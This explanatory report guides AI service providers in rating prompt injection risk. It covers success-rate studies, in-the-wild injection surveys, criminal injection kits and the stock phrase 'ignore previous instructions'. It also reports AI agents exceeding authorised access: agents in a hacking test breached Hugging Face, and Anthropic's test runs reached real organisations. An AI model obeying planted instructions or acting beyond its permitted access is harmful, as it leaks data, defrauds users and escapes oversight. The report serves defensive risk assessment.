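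The ministry's main scenarios here are direct prompt injection that steals data from the store and indirect prompt injection through a stored file. In the first, an employee or a thief with a stolen login could do great harm by extracting the designs. Medium likelihood seems right because ordinary access is enough, though only a few hundred people have it and the company can trace each account. An outsider's file is less worrying because its author has to get it into the store and wait for someone to ask a relevant question, without seeing the result. If the attack works, an employee gets a misleading answer. This rating assumes that the chat window does not load outside links or images, since EchoLeak used such loading to get data out.

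The other example is a public chatbot that looks up information on the internet, such as one a travel company might use to answer questions about destinations. Anyone can message it or publish a page it might read, but it has no access to private documents. The ministry expects visitors to try to steal the system prompt or overload the service. It also expects hidden instructions on web pages to cause improper answers.

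Visitors will almost certainly extract the system prompt eventually, but this will hardly matter if the prompt contains no passwords or other secrets. Overloading is more serious. The ministry points out that an attacker can stop the service for everyone without exhausting the computers, because a flood of requests through the same API key, the code that identifies the travel company to its model supplier, can use up the company's allowance. The ministry's main scenarios for the internal chatbot do not include denial of service, presumably because employees have less reason to attack it and can use an ordinary search instead. A planted web page might send travellers to a fraudulent booking site, where some could lose money.

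Attacks on the public chatbot are therefore more likely, but the more harmful attack is on the internal chatbot. A company that checks only its public services because it assumes outsiders can't reach the others would miss the worst of the four or five scenarios that matter here.

### Adding the ability to send email

The ministry left AI agents out of the guideline because it could not yet settle their particular threats and defences. Cisco objected that the ministry's own system diagram already included an orchestrator connected to outside systems, which covers most of what an agent needs. The ministry kept the exclusion. A provider with an agent can still use the two factors to see clearly what the new ability changes.

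If the manufacturer lets its internal chatbot read incoming mail and send replies, the indirect injection that used to mislead one employee can now make the chatbot send the contracts to a stranger. This raises the harm from medium to high. The likelihood rises too, because the attacker now needs only an email address, rather than a way to get a file into the document store, and can easily send another message if the first fails.

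Letting the agent send mail raises the harm a successful attack could do, and letting it read outsiders' mail raises the likelihood of one. If the agent could send mail but read only documents that employees had written, the potential harm would still be high, but an outsider would have a much harder time reaching the model. If it could read outside mail but only draft replies for an employee to check, an attacker could still reach the model easily but would have less to gain.

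For the public chatbot, the new ability makes direct injection dangerous. Previously, this kind of attack revealed nothing worse than a system prompt. Now any visitor could try to make the chatbot send fraudulent messages from the travel company's address, see whether the attempt worked, and try again.

| Service and scenario | Harm | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Internal chatbot: an employee or stolen login extracts confidential documents | High | Medium |
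| Internal chatbot: an outsider's file distorts an answer | Medium | Low |
| Public chatbot: a visitor extracts the system prompt | Low | High |
| Public chatbot: a visitor uses up the computing budget or API allowance | Medium | Medium |
| Public chatbot: a web page plants a false answer | Medium | Medium |
| Internal chatbot with email: a stranger's message makes it send documents out | High | Medium |
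| Public chatbot with email: a visitor makes it send fraudulent messages | High | High |

These ratings are illustrative, and a company with other documents or customers would rate the risks differently. The conclusion that risk rises as the AI can do more is better supported. Mayur Sewani, a researcher at the security company Forcepoint, also argued in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* that an AI that can only summarise pages is a low risk, while one that can send email, run commands or make payments is a high-impact target. One of the hidden instructions he found on the web contained a PayPal link, a fixed sum of $5,000 and every step needed to make the payment.

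Web search can have the same effect as email. Researchers at Smart Labs AI and the University of Augsburg studied agents that could search both internal files and the web. Help Net Security's *AI agents can leak company data through simple web searches* describes how an attacker could use that combination to take company data during an ordinary task. A company that merged the ministry's two chatbots would create a leak that neither chatbot has alone, and it would have to write new scenarios instead of copying the old ratings.

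### Why likelihood is hard to estimate

Past incidents predict attacks on a service less reliably than past failures predict hard disk failures, because attackers react to precautions. They look for the weakest target, change their method when a defence appears and borrow tools from one another. A service with no incidents last year may have had good defences, or attackers may not have targeted it yet.

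The likelihood of a harmful attack depends on how many attempts people make and how often they succeed. Evidence about attempts is limited. In 2026 Google searched a public archive of web pages for hidden instructions to AI systems, while Forcepoint looked for phrases such as "Ignore previous instructions". Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that both found pranks as well as attempts to steal credentials or delete files. Google counted 32 per cent more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. Neither found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, but Forcepoint saw the same templates on several sites, which suggests that some attackers share tools.

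This evidence supports a medium rating for the travel chatbot, which reads the kind of page that Google searched. It is much less useful for the manufacturer's email agent, because nobody can search private mailboxes in the same way. A count of planted instructions also does not show how many of them worked.

### One attempt and many

If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If *k* attempts are independent, they all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The earlier figure of about 63 per cent came from this formula, with *p* = 1 per cent and *k* = 100.

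For small *p*, the result depends almost entirely on the product *kp*. A defence that cuts *p* tenfold, to 0.1 per cent, lowers the probability after 100 attempts to about 10 per cent, but after 1,000 attempts it is back to 63 per cent. This matters because attempts against AI services are often easy to automate. They can also come from many different people, as when an email agent reads thousands of strangers' messages a week. *AgentCanary* (2026), a framework for testing agents, notes that even moderate success rates add up to a substantial risk as agents handle more interactions.

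The formula shows why a small *p* is not reassuring, but it is a poor predictor of what will happen to a real service because real attempts are not independent.

Sometimes this makes the formula too pessimistic. Suppose an injection always works on one service in a hundred and never works on the others. Its average success rate is 1 per cent, but a hundred attempts against a service picked at random also have only a 1 per cent chance of succeeding. More generally, for a given average *p*, repeated attempts are less likely to break a target picked at random when the success rate varies between targets.

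A provider whose assistant withstands 1,000 automated attacks may have tested it against only a few tricks, because many of the attacks can repeat the same one. Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH used two automated attack tools against a small model, and the tools produced 7,132 and 4,282 working attacks. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands* (2026) explains that both tools tended to reuse a trick once it had worked, such as telling the agent that the user's task was already finished. The tools' checks for variety measured only differences in wording, so a tool could pass them by changing capital letters.

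Learning from failed attempts has the opposite effect and raises the chance of success. If an attacker starts with a 1 per cent chance and each failure raises that chance by one percentage point, the chance of success within ten attempts is 43 per cent, compared with under 10 per cent if *p* stayed at 1 per cent.

*BrowseSafe++* (2026) shows both kinds of error in one experiment. The researchers gave seven AI agents 1,024 tasks containing injections and allowed up to 64 attempts per task, revising the injection after each failure. The original injections succeeded on 0.49 per cent of tasks against OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 2.05 per cent against Anthropic's Sonnet 5. For 64 independent attempts at those rates, the formula gives 27 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 73 per cent for Sonnet 5. The measured rates were 65 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 31 per cent for Sonnet 5.

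The fixed injections therefore ranked the two models in the wrong order for anyone facing a persistent attacker. This may be because Sonnet 5's early failures came from a small group of tasks that were easy to attack, while GPT-5.5's reactions helped attackers more in revising their injections, but the totals alone are not enough to confirm this. Revised injections succeeded against the other five agents on 79 to 95 per cent of tasks, although the original injections had succeeded on no more than 4 per cent against any of the seven.

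### What current success rates measure

Attack success rates depend on what a test counts. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a public contest run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems. The 464 participants made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded, or about 3 per cent. Rates for individual models ranged from 0.5 to 8.5 per cent. The organisers counted an attack as successful only if the agent did what the attacker wanted and hid this from the user, so a looser rule would have given higher rates. Clumsy attempts also lower the average without making the best attacker any less dangerous.

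Other researchers count the scenarios in which an attack eventually succeeds. *AutoPI* (2026) reports this share for each number of attempts allowed. This is more useful to a provider, since a thief may need only one success. The difference can be large. Waterloo and its partners built a defence that let through fewer than half a per cent of ready-made attacks in a standard test. Attackers who rewrote their injections about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10 per cent of 40 tasks, which the researchers had chosen because simple attacks already worked on them against an unprotected model.

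*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that 4 of the 26 models tested by the security company Zscaler made a fraudulent payment. This shows that the attack can succeed against some current models, but 4 in 26 is a proportion of models, not the chance that a given agent will pay.

The measured success rate of an attack also depends on how success is judged. In *INFUSE* (2026), a language model judged that 19.6 per cent of attacked runs had gone wrong, while a check based on fixed rules put the figure at 15.4 per cent for the same attacks and agents.

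Developers publish their own robustness figures. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's October 2026 results for that model as 99.99 per cent against direct injection and 97.13 per cent against indirect injection. If both figures are shares of test cases, indirect injection succeeded nearly 300 times as often. The indirect figure is the relevant one for the manufacturer's email agent. To turn it into a likelihood, the manufacturer would need to know how many attempts each test case allowed and how closely the cases resemble its own mail.

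The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows how much such a figure depends on the design of the test. Gray Swan recorded 85 tasks that coding agents and personal agents had carried out, and chose places in them where a malicious outsider could realistically insert a long text. It replayed each task on the new model with an injection written by Shade, an AI attacker trained on methods from Gray Swan's contests, and counted a success if the model achieved the attacker's goal. The developer warns against using the results to compare models, because a replayed task can behave oddly on a different model and because Shade had trained against Anthropic's Claude models. A low rate for another company's model could partly reflect Shade's training against Claude.

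The attacker's persistence matters in every test. A rate measured with a fixed list of old injections mostly shows how well a model handles those injections. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, by staff at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, calls for tests that adapt to the system under attack. Salbego (2026), in *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents*, also presents an adaptive method, drawn from a study of 14 models.

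The risk also depends on which service the agent works with. In *Divide and Inject* (2026), a study of injections split into fragments, attacks on GPT-5.6-Luna succeeded in 37 per cent of cases with email, 7.4 per cent with the code-hosting site GitHub and none with the chat program Slack. These percentages are consistent with 27 test cases per service. If that is how many there were, the true success rate with Slack could still be around 10 per cent, so the result does not prove that Slack is safe.

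The success rate also depends on the attacker's goal. *BrowseSafe++* separated injections that aimed to distort an answer from those that aimed to change something in an application. Against Sonnet 5, the revised attacks succeeded on 41 per cent of tasks when the goal was to distort an answer and 8 per cent when it was to make a change. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 81 and 29 per cent. The rates for answers are therefore the relevant ones for the travel chatbot, and the rates for changes are the relevant ones for the email agent. Choosing a better model would reduce the risk to both services but not remove it, since attacks succeeded against all seven agents on 28 per cent of the tasks.

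Test designers may have an incentive to report high attack success rates, while developers have an incentive to report low ones. PromptArmor, a security vendor, promotes its *FrontierBreach* benchmark by claiming higher attack success on leading models than its rivals achieve. Such a benchmark can still reveal real weaknesses, but its average success rate reflects a search for attacks that work.

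A provider can use published attack success rates to confirm that its model is not immune, and perhaps to choose between models. To rate likelihood for its own service, it needs to test its own scenarios, with the service's tools and permissions switched on and a stated number of attempts. The OWASP guide warns that conclusions about a model do not automatically apply to the product around it, and advises recording the model version, configuration and assumed attacker with every test result.

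### Scores, words and numbers

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. Its base score combines how easily an attacker can reach and exploit a flaw with the effect on confidentiality, integrity and availability. The base score measures severity rather than risk, because it leaves out how many people are trying to exploit the flaw and what a particular company would lose. The standard has optional adjustments for both, but a provider has to supply most of that information itself.

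A severity score can depend heavily on one judgement. EchoLeak's score of 9.3, under version 3.1 of the standard, is based on the attack needing no action by the user. If an assessor counted the employee's question to Copilot as an action, the same flaw would score 8.2 and its label would drop from "critical" to "high".

CVSS also suits flaws that can be exploited either reliably or not at all. Its measure of attack complexity has only two values, and the lower one assumes that an attacker can expect repeatable success. An injection that works once in fifty attempts fits neither value well. Many model weaknesses never get a score. Promptfoo's *Adaptive Web Agent Prompt Injection* (2026), an entry in a database of AI weaknesses, has no severity rating, and Promptfoo says its identifier is not an official CVE number.

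OWASP volunteers are working on an AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), which supplements CVSS with features of agents such as autonomy and tool use. These features, which CVSS omits, explain why the email agent is more dangerous than the chatbot. But experts still have to choose how much each feature counts, so a score depends on their judgment even when it is given to a decimal place. Until someone compares the scores with actual losses, they are better for ranking a long list of agents than for deciding how much to spend on one.

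Ratings of high, medium and low are easier to understand and don't imply precision, but two likelihoods rated "medium" might be 2 per cent and 30 per cent a year. Some companies make this worse by numbering the levels from 1 to 3 and multiplying harm by likelihood. A rude poem that customers will certainly obtain scores 1 × 3, and an unlikely leak of every customer's records scores 3 × 1. The scores are equal even though the leak would be far more than three times as harmful as the poem.

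When people estimate a risk in numbers, they have to state what they believe, and they can compare the risk with the cost of reducing it. Suppose the manufacturer estimates a 2 to 20 per cent chance each year that its email agent leaks contracts, and that a leak would cost £500,000. The expected loss is between £10,000 and £100,000 a year. A defence that halves the chance saves between £5,000 and £50,000 a year, so it is worth buying at £3,000 even if the lowest estimate is right. At £30,000, it pays for itself only if the yearly chance is at least 12 per cent, so the manufacturer would have to investigate further or find a cheaper way to limit the damage.

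The case against putting numbers on risk is good against single figures but weaker against ranges. People forget where a figure came from, so "eleven per cent" in a board paper looks like a measurement even if an engineer chose it because 5 seemed low and 20 seemed high. A figure based on fixed attacks may also be too low by a factor of ten or more once attackers adapt, as it was for all seven agents in *BrowseSafe++*. The manufacturer's range, however, spans a factor of ten and still settles the decision about the £3,000 defence.

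For a small service with few scenarios, plain ratings with written definitions are usually enough to decide what to fix first. A provider needs numbers when a defence is expensive or when it must choose between two "high" risks. It should then record the range of each estimate, the evidence behind each end and the number of attempts it assumed, so that later readers can tell test results from guesses.

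## When an attack is new and how it reaches deployed services

A provider's risk estimates can go out of date when somebody announces a new attack. But people use "new" to mean at least four different things, and a response that suits one may be wasted on another.

### Four meanings of "new"

A new class of attack exploits a weakness that defenders were not looking for. Indirect prompt injection was a new class when *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, February 2023) introduced it. Until then, researchers had assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the language model. Some products filtered what users typed but not what the model retrieved, so a stricter filter on user input would not have stopped the attack. A provider facing a new class has to repeat its risk assessment and decide whether features that looked safe are still worth having.

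A new variant exploits a known weakness in a form that existing defences may not recognise. *Notes from Underground*, a study of criminal forums by the email security company Proofpoint, describes several. One tool hides an instruction in an email as white text on a white background. Criminals also plan to hide instructions in the text descriptions attached to images in advertisements. A provider that removes white text but passes image descriptions to its model would stop the first variant and miss the second. *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that agents will read anything in a file called AGENTS.md, where programmers leave guidance for coding agents.

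The provider should add the variant to its tests, check whether it gets past the defences and adjust them if it does. A redesign is rarely necessary. If the assistant cannot send files to strangers, the provider can wait until the next regular update to address a new way of asking it to do so. Because there will always be another variant, Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, treats the defence of Google's office software as continuous work.

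Sometimes an old attack becomes possible because the provider has added a feature. Criminals have long sent calendar invitations with links to pages that collect passwords, but these work only if somebody clicks the link. If an assistant reads the calendar to summarise the day's meetings, a malicious invitation can work without a click. In Proofpoint's example, the invitation appears in the victim's calendar before the victim accepts it, and its "agenda" contains instructions for the assistant to upload financial data and then delete the evidence. The time to catch this is before release, when the provider can assess the feature as if it were a small new service. The provider might decide, for example, that the assistant will ignore invitations from strangers until the employee accepts them. News about attacks is little help, because nobody outside the provider knows which features it is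 about to release.

Finally, a known attack may become cheaper, or a new kind of attacker may start using it. Proofpoint found tools for generating injections on sale for about $150 a month, so a buyer no longer needs to know how to write one. The provider should raise its estimate of how likely the attack is, which may justify a defence it had rejected as too expensive. If it expects many more attempts, it may also need to limit how much one sender can submit and handle alerts faster.

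A provider may need to respond to one report in more than one way. The calendar attack depends on a new feature, and criminals can buy a tool to carry it out. A provider with a calendar assistant should therefore restrict the feature and raise the attack's likelihood rating, while a provider without one does not need to do either.

### Indirect prompt injection from research to crime

Greshake and colleagues tested their attack on real products as well as on applications they had built themselves. The Bing chatbot in the sidebar of Microsoft's Edge browser could read whatever page the user had open. The researchers found that text on the page could control the chatbot, even when the text was invisible to the user. They also attacked code-completion tools. They foresaw data theft, fraud, false summaries, and emails that would make one assistant pass the injection on to others. Their demonstrations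 showed that the attack was practical, but the researchers did not measure how often it succeeded or look for criminals using it.

Researchers then found the same weakness in one product after another, including about a dozen before EchoLeak in June 2025. Their findings show what an attacker could have done.

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) looked for injections that people had planted on real websites. They took 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and searched the pages for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". More than half of the 27,860 matches were harmless text, such as tutorials about prompt injection. That left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about 8 pages in every million. The pages came from only 285 of the 24.8 million hosts in the sample.

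The researchers also searched two databases of internet-connected machines, which raised the total to 15,387 injections. Few of them looked criminal. The most common aim was to spoil the output of any AI that read the page, for instance by making it return random numbers. In 4,093 cases the text was meant to stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material, and in 3,096 it was a trap to expose bots, such as a request that any AI filling in a form include a particular word. Only 13 were meant to steal data, and 9 of those targeted only the system prompt.

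Khodayari and colleagues then gave 13 models 100 of the pages, each in four formats, and asked for summaries. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6 per cent. The rate was 8 per cent for small models that received plain text, probably because removing a page's formatting also removes the signs that some of the text was hidden. A provider can act on this result by checking how its software prepares web pages for the model. The experiment is less informative about agents, since the models had no tools and could only write summaries.

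The researchers found copies from a year earlier for 8,620 of the pages, and about two thirds of those copies already contained an injection. People were therefore planting instructions for AI on the web by October 2024, about 20 months after Greshake and colleagues described the attack.

Google published its own study of Common Crawl in April 2026. The archive adds 2 to 3 billion pages a month, mostly static pages from the English-speaking web. Software first picked out pages containing well-known injection phrases. Gemini then classified each phrase as part of the page's subject or suspiciously out of place, and people checked the results. Google found pranks, malicious instructions, advice to AI systems on how to summarise a page, attempts to promote a business, and a trap that sent AI visitors to a page that never finished loading. The 32 per cent rise between November 2025 and February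 2026 counts only malicious detections.

Google gave this percentage without the number of pages or detections, so the rise could be a few dozen cases or several thousand. It is also unclear what counts as malicious. In its headings, Google applies the word only to stealing data and destroying files, whereas Help Net Security includes search-engine manipulation. One person can also cause a jump in the total. Khodayari and colleagues found one template on 548 pages of a single host, and the owner of such a site could add hundreds of detections by editing one line.

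The study also missed a good deal, because Common Crawl contains little social media and a search for familiar phrases misses unusual ones. Google read the increase as a sign of growing interest, which seems fair, but a provider should not raise its own likelihood estimate by 32 per cent because of it. Perhaps more usefully, Google also observed that researchers had published effective data-theft prompts in 2025, but it saw little sign that attackers had started using them on the web.

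Clearer criminal cases appeared in 2026. *Fooling AI Agents*, by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, covers injections on live websites. Proofpoint cites one from a scam page, where hidden text was meant to get the scam past AI systems that review ads.

In July, Zscaler reported two websites built to deceive AI agents. One offered a Python library, a package of ready-made code, and included off-screen instructions for agents to pay a licence fee in cryptocurrency. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* quotes Zscaler's Amit Banker, who suspects that the attacker kept the fee between $1 and $5 to stay within agents' spending limits. Zscaler traced the attacker to ten code repositories connected with similar sites. The attacker's wallet had received some payments, but none for the amount the site requested.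 There is good evidence of deliberate fraud, but not that any agent outside Zscaler's tests had paid.

Proofpoint's report on the criminal tools also dates from July 2026, nearly three and a half years after the first paper. Underhill (2026) covered the findings in August in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*. The tools produce emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages containing injections. Proofpoint examined advertisements and samples but gave no count of buyers or victims. Some of the products may not work. For example, one sample PDF has its instruction in a part of the file that an AI system might never process.

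Criminals have been slow to adopt the attack. Proofpoint speculates that they have little incentive to change while deceiving people still works so well. Google points out that AI systems used to be unreliable at carrying out harmful actions, even when an attacker controlled them. Both companies expect more attacks as AI systems become more capable and more common. They have products to defend or sell, but the economics support their prediction. At $5 a payment, a criminal would need 30 successful frauds a month to cover a $150 subscription, while one company's confidential accounts could be worth far more. The small number of attacks recorded so far is therefore little reassurance for a provider whose agent can read such accounts and send email.

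### Counting flaws in AI products

OWASP's *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01*, released in June 2026, reviews the security of AI agents. According to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*, the 2025 edition listed threats that seemed plausible, while a year later OWASP could cite CVEs, suppliers' warnings or reports of breaches for nearly every category of risk. OWASP also linked prompt injection to six of the ten categories in its list of the main risks for agents.

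OWASP tracked 53 agent projects, 28 of which were coding agents. It also counted security advisories, which are public notices of flaws from a project's maintainers. The five projects with the most advisories were n8n (57), Claude Code (22), AutoGPT (15), Dify (13) and Roo-Code (11).

These figures give little support to the claim that coding agents are at the centre of the problem, although Help Net Security presents them as further evidence for it. Nearly half of the 118 advisories concern n8n, which automates work between business applications. Claude Code and Roo-Code, the two coding agents among the five, account for 33, or 28 per cent. A long list of advisories also does not prove that a product is unsafe, because maintainers who invite researchers to look for flaws and publish every repair will have more advisories than those who repair flaws quietly.

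The change between OWASP's two editions shows that AI-related CVEs have become more common, but not how fast. Any growth rate depends on which flaws count as AI-related. OWASP's examples include CVE-2025-6514, a flaw in widely used software for MCP connectors that lets an attacker run code and is rated 9.6 out of 10 for severity. Another is CVE-2026-22708 in the coding tool Cursor, where the attack exploits the commands that the agent may run without asking. A strict count of flaws peculiar to AI might include only the Cursor case, while counting every flaw in any server or package that an AI service uses would give a total many times larger.

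A CVE count can also miss attacks that involve no programming mistake. The supplier of a connector called postmark-mcp released fifteen clean versions, then added a line of code that sent users' data elsewhere. The supplier added the line deliberately, so searching for accidental flaws would be the wrong way to find it.

Even a consistent count can rise when products are no less safe than before. The number of published flaws is roughly *N* × *f* × *d* × *p*, where *N* is the number of products, *f* the average number of flaws in each, *d* the share of flaws that researchers discover and *p* the share of discoveries that somebody publishes. Suppose the number of products doubles in a year and researchers discover 15 per cent of the flaws instead of 10. If *f* and *p* stay the same, the number of published flaws triples, even though the average product has no more flaws than before.

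Counts of malicious material have the same problem. Palmer (2026), in *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools*, reports that the security company ESET found a big rise in suspicious and malicious toolsets. To judge whether installing a toolset has become more dangerous, a provider would need to compare the share that were malicious in each period, using the same test. A larger collection or a more sensitive scanner can raise the total even if that share stays the same.

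The totals still matter. A provider that uses ten agent components has to deal with every flaw that researchers publish in them, whatever caused the increase, and attackers can read about the same flaws. Seven of the projects that OWASP tracked release new versions at least daily, and the fastest averaged one every eight hours. A provider that approved a component last month may therefore be running different code now, perhaps with a new feature that makes an old attack possible. Total counts help a provider plan how many people should handle updates. To estimate the likelihood of an attack on its own service, it needs to know which of the flaws are in components it runs and whether an outsider can reach them.

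### AI agents as attackers

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, reported an intrusion that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out from start to finish. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) contrasts this with earlier attacks, in which attackers used AI to write malicious code and phishing emails or to automate single tasks. OWASP's review attributes a similar case, the LiteLLM package compromise in March 2026, to a bot that needed no human direction after its launch.

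Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, a few days after the intrusion. The agents entered through flaws in the software that processes datasets and used stolen credentials to reach other internal systems. The company's records of the attack contained more than 17,000 events. The company found that the intruder had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and it was still checking whether the intrusion affected customers' data. It found no sign that anyone had altered the models or datasets it offers to the public.

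Hugging Face first noticed the attack through a monitoring system that uses a language model to sort security alerts. The system connected several signals that might have looked unimportant separately. Staff then tried to reconstruct the attack with commercial AI models, but the models refused. The records were full of real attack commands, and the models' guardrails could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the records from leaving the company. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. It now advises other companies to choose and test such a model before they need one.

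The company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the credentials and tightened its rules for what may run on its systems. It called in outside investigators and informed the police. It also changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day. The intruder had been moving between systems over a weekend, which suggests the earlier alerts were too slow for an attacker that works continuously.

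On 16 July Hugging Face did not know which model the agents used. It thought the attacker might have jailbroken a commercial model or used an unrestricted one that anyone can download. On 21 July OpenAI published an account that identified the agents as its own. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* presents both companies' accounts. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that the agents had been taking part in a test of their hacking abilities.

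The source was not publicly identified for five days, and Hugging Face had to contain the intrusion without that information. The case only partly fits the definition of an external attack, because the agents came from outside but apparently no person had chosen Hugging Face as a target. That distinction made little difference to the repairs but matters more for estimating likelihood. The chance of another such accident depends on how carefully AI developers isolate their tests, while the chance of a criminal attack depends on what criminals can gain and afford.

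Hugging Face concluded that autonomous tools lower the cost of a long and complex attack. That may well be true, but this case is weak evidence for it because a leading AI developer supplied the models and computing power, and a criminal group might have neither. The evidence about speed is stronger, because the agents carried out thousands of actions over a weekend. A provider that waits until Monday morning to read its logs should assume that such an attacker could finish before then.

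## How providers monitor attack trends

Monitoring attack trends means regularly collecting outside information about new attack methods and assessing how they affect one's own service. The assessment takes most of the effort. Reading security news doesn't make a service safer unless the security team also checks what it learns against its own system.

### What scanning, testing and log-watching miss

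Companies tend to confuse attack-trend monitoring with red teaming, service monitoring and vulnerability scanning. Service monitoring is watching one's own logs and the service's behaviour for signs of attack. Vulnerability scanning uses software to compare a company's installed programs with lists of published flaws. A provider needs all four activities, as shown by the calendar attack that Proofpoint described, in which an invitation's "agenda" instructs an assistant to upload financial data.

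The provider can learn of the method through attack-trend monitoring before anyone tries it on its own assistant, but it still won't know whether the assistant would obey. Red teamers can find out by sending a similar invitation to a test copy, but their result holds only for the version they tested, and they try only methods they know or can think up. A vulnerability scanner would find nothing wrong with the invitation, because the attack doesn't rely on a published software flaw. But it could find an outdated calendar package that lets strangers read files on the server, which testers focused on invitations might overlook. Service monitoring could show that the assistant opened the accounts folder just after reading a stranger's invitation. This works even for unpublished methods, but only after the attack has begun.

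Red teams get much of their material from monitoring attack trends. In its *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2024), the Japan AI Safety Institute tells providers to keep up with the latest attack methods, and doubts that standard evaluation tools alone can confirm whether defences are adequate. The guide's procedure has 15 steps. In the first five, the provider decides to form a red team, finds the money and people, makes a plan, prepares a test environment and agrees whom to alert if something goes wrong. In the next five, the team works out risk scenarios from the system's design, turns them into attack scenarios, carries them out and keeps records. It tries individual prompts before attacking the whole system. The last five steps cover analysis, reports, an improvement plan and a follow-up.

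The guide covers tests before and after release, and their scope depends on where the model came from. A provider that has fine-tuned a model needs tests tailored to that model. A provider that uses a model through an external API may also need to test the connection. The institute includes fairness, privacy and other safety concerns in red teaming, so a provider that wants only a security test has to leave those out of its plan.

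### Where the information comes from

In December 2025 an expert panel at Japan's communications ministry (総務省) published a list of ten kinds of source on new threats and defences. The panel recommends the preprint site arXiv for speed and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI, for methods, defences and cases involving real products. The AI Incident Database collects reports from around the world, and a Japanese portal run by KDDI Research organises research and foreign guidelines. The other sources are white papers from governments and research institutes, vendors' product information, security conferences, news sites and company blogs, social media, and GitHub.

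The panel explains what each source is good for but gives little guidance on how far to trust it. Surprisingly, it also leaves out the CVE catalogue and suppliers' security advisories. Providers can often act on these the same day because they list the affected product and versions.

| Source | What it reports | Speed | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE entries and supplier advisories | A flaw in a named product, usually with the affected versions | Often the day of disclosure | Good on products and versions, but suppliers differ on what deserves an entry |
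| MITRE ATLAS | Attack methods, defences and real cases | Slower, because editors have to classify the material | Good for understanding a method, poor for judging how common it is |
| OWASP lists | The main categories of risk | New editions roughly every year or two | Reflects many specialists' views, but too general for urgent decisions |
| Research papers | New methods, usually with experiments | Sometimes years before criminals use the method | Varies; preprints have had no peer review, and the tested system may differ from the provider's |
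| AI developers' threat reports | Attacks and misuse that developers found on their own systems | After an internal investigation | Based on logs that outsiders cannot see or check |
| Sharing groups | Members' incidents and early warnings | Possibly within hours | Depends on the members and what they agree to disclose |
| Bug bounties | Flaws in the provider's own service | As soon as a researcher reports one | The provider can check each report itself |
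| Government bulletins | A selection of news from other sources | Weeks or months | Careful selection, but second-hand |

A provider that follows only CVE entries will miss weaknesses that a supplier doesn't consider to be flaws. In July 2026 the security company Wiz described GhostApproval, a pattern it had found in six AI coding tools. A programmer approves a change to what looks like a harmless file, but the file is a link to a sensitive one. According to IPA's *AI セキュリティ短信 2026 年 8 月号* (2026), AWS, Cursor and Google assigned CVE numbers and fixed their products. Anthropic considered the finding outside its threat model, the list of attacks it designs against, though it said its tool warns users before writing to sensitive files.

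AI developers can report incidents that nobody else could count. Anthropic, for example, reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its models could have reached the internet, and found three cases of unauthorised access to real organisations. Outsiders cannot check whether it found them all, so such reports give providers good evidence that a type of incident can happen, but weaker evidence of how often it does.

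A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outside researchers who privately report flaws in a company's service. It is the only source in the table that is specific to the provider's own system. However, someone has to read and answer every report, and a company that takes more than a few days will annoy the researchers it wants to attract.

Companies also exchange warnings in closed groups, often about incidents they would not make public. Members usually label each warning to show how widely it may be shared. In August 2026, participants in the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group led by the chip company NVIDIA, published SAFE, a draft scheme for sharing information about AI security incidents. According to IPA, the draft proposes vendor-neutral management and structured reviews covering all the software used to run AI. It is still a request for comments, so providers cannot yet rely on it for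 warnings.

### IPA's bulletin

IPA's bulletin saves readers much of the work of finding and sorting reports. The August 2026 issue has 53 items in 58 pages, arranged in four groups: protecting AI, using AI for security, countering attacks that use AI, and AI safety. The first group is the most relevant to an AI provider. Its 21 items cover about nine weeks, and even a small company can read two or three items a week.

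In its opening summary, IPA gives each example one of seven labels. Four cover announcements by authorities, announcements by the organisations involved, announcements by industry bodies, and third parties' counts of public data. Two cover security vendors' work, one for events observed in real use and the other for the vendor's own research. The seventh is for attacks reproduced only in a test environment.

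These labels help a provider decide how fast to respond. CHAINDROP, a self-spreading program that infected more than 400 software packages, is labeled as seen in real use. GuardFall, a technique that bypasses the command checks of 10 out of 11 open-source agents, is labeled as shown in test environments, and it requires settings such as automatic execution. A provider whose coding agent uses the affected packages should investigate CHAINDROP the same day. GuardFall can usually wait for the next round of tests, unless the provider has turned on automatic execution.

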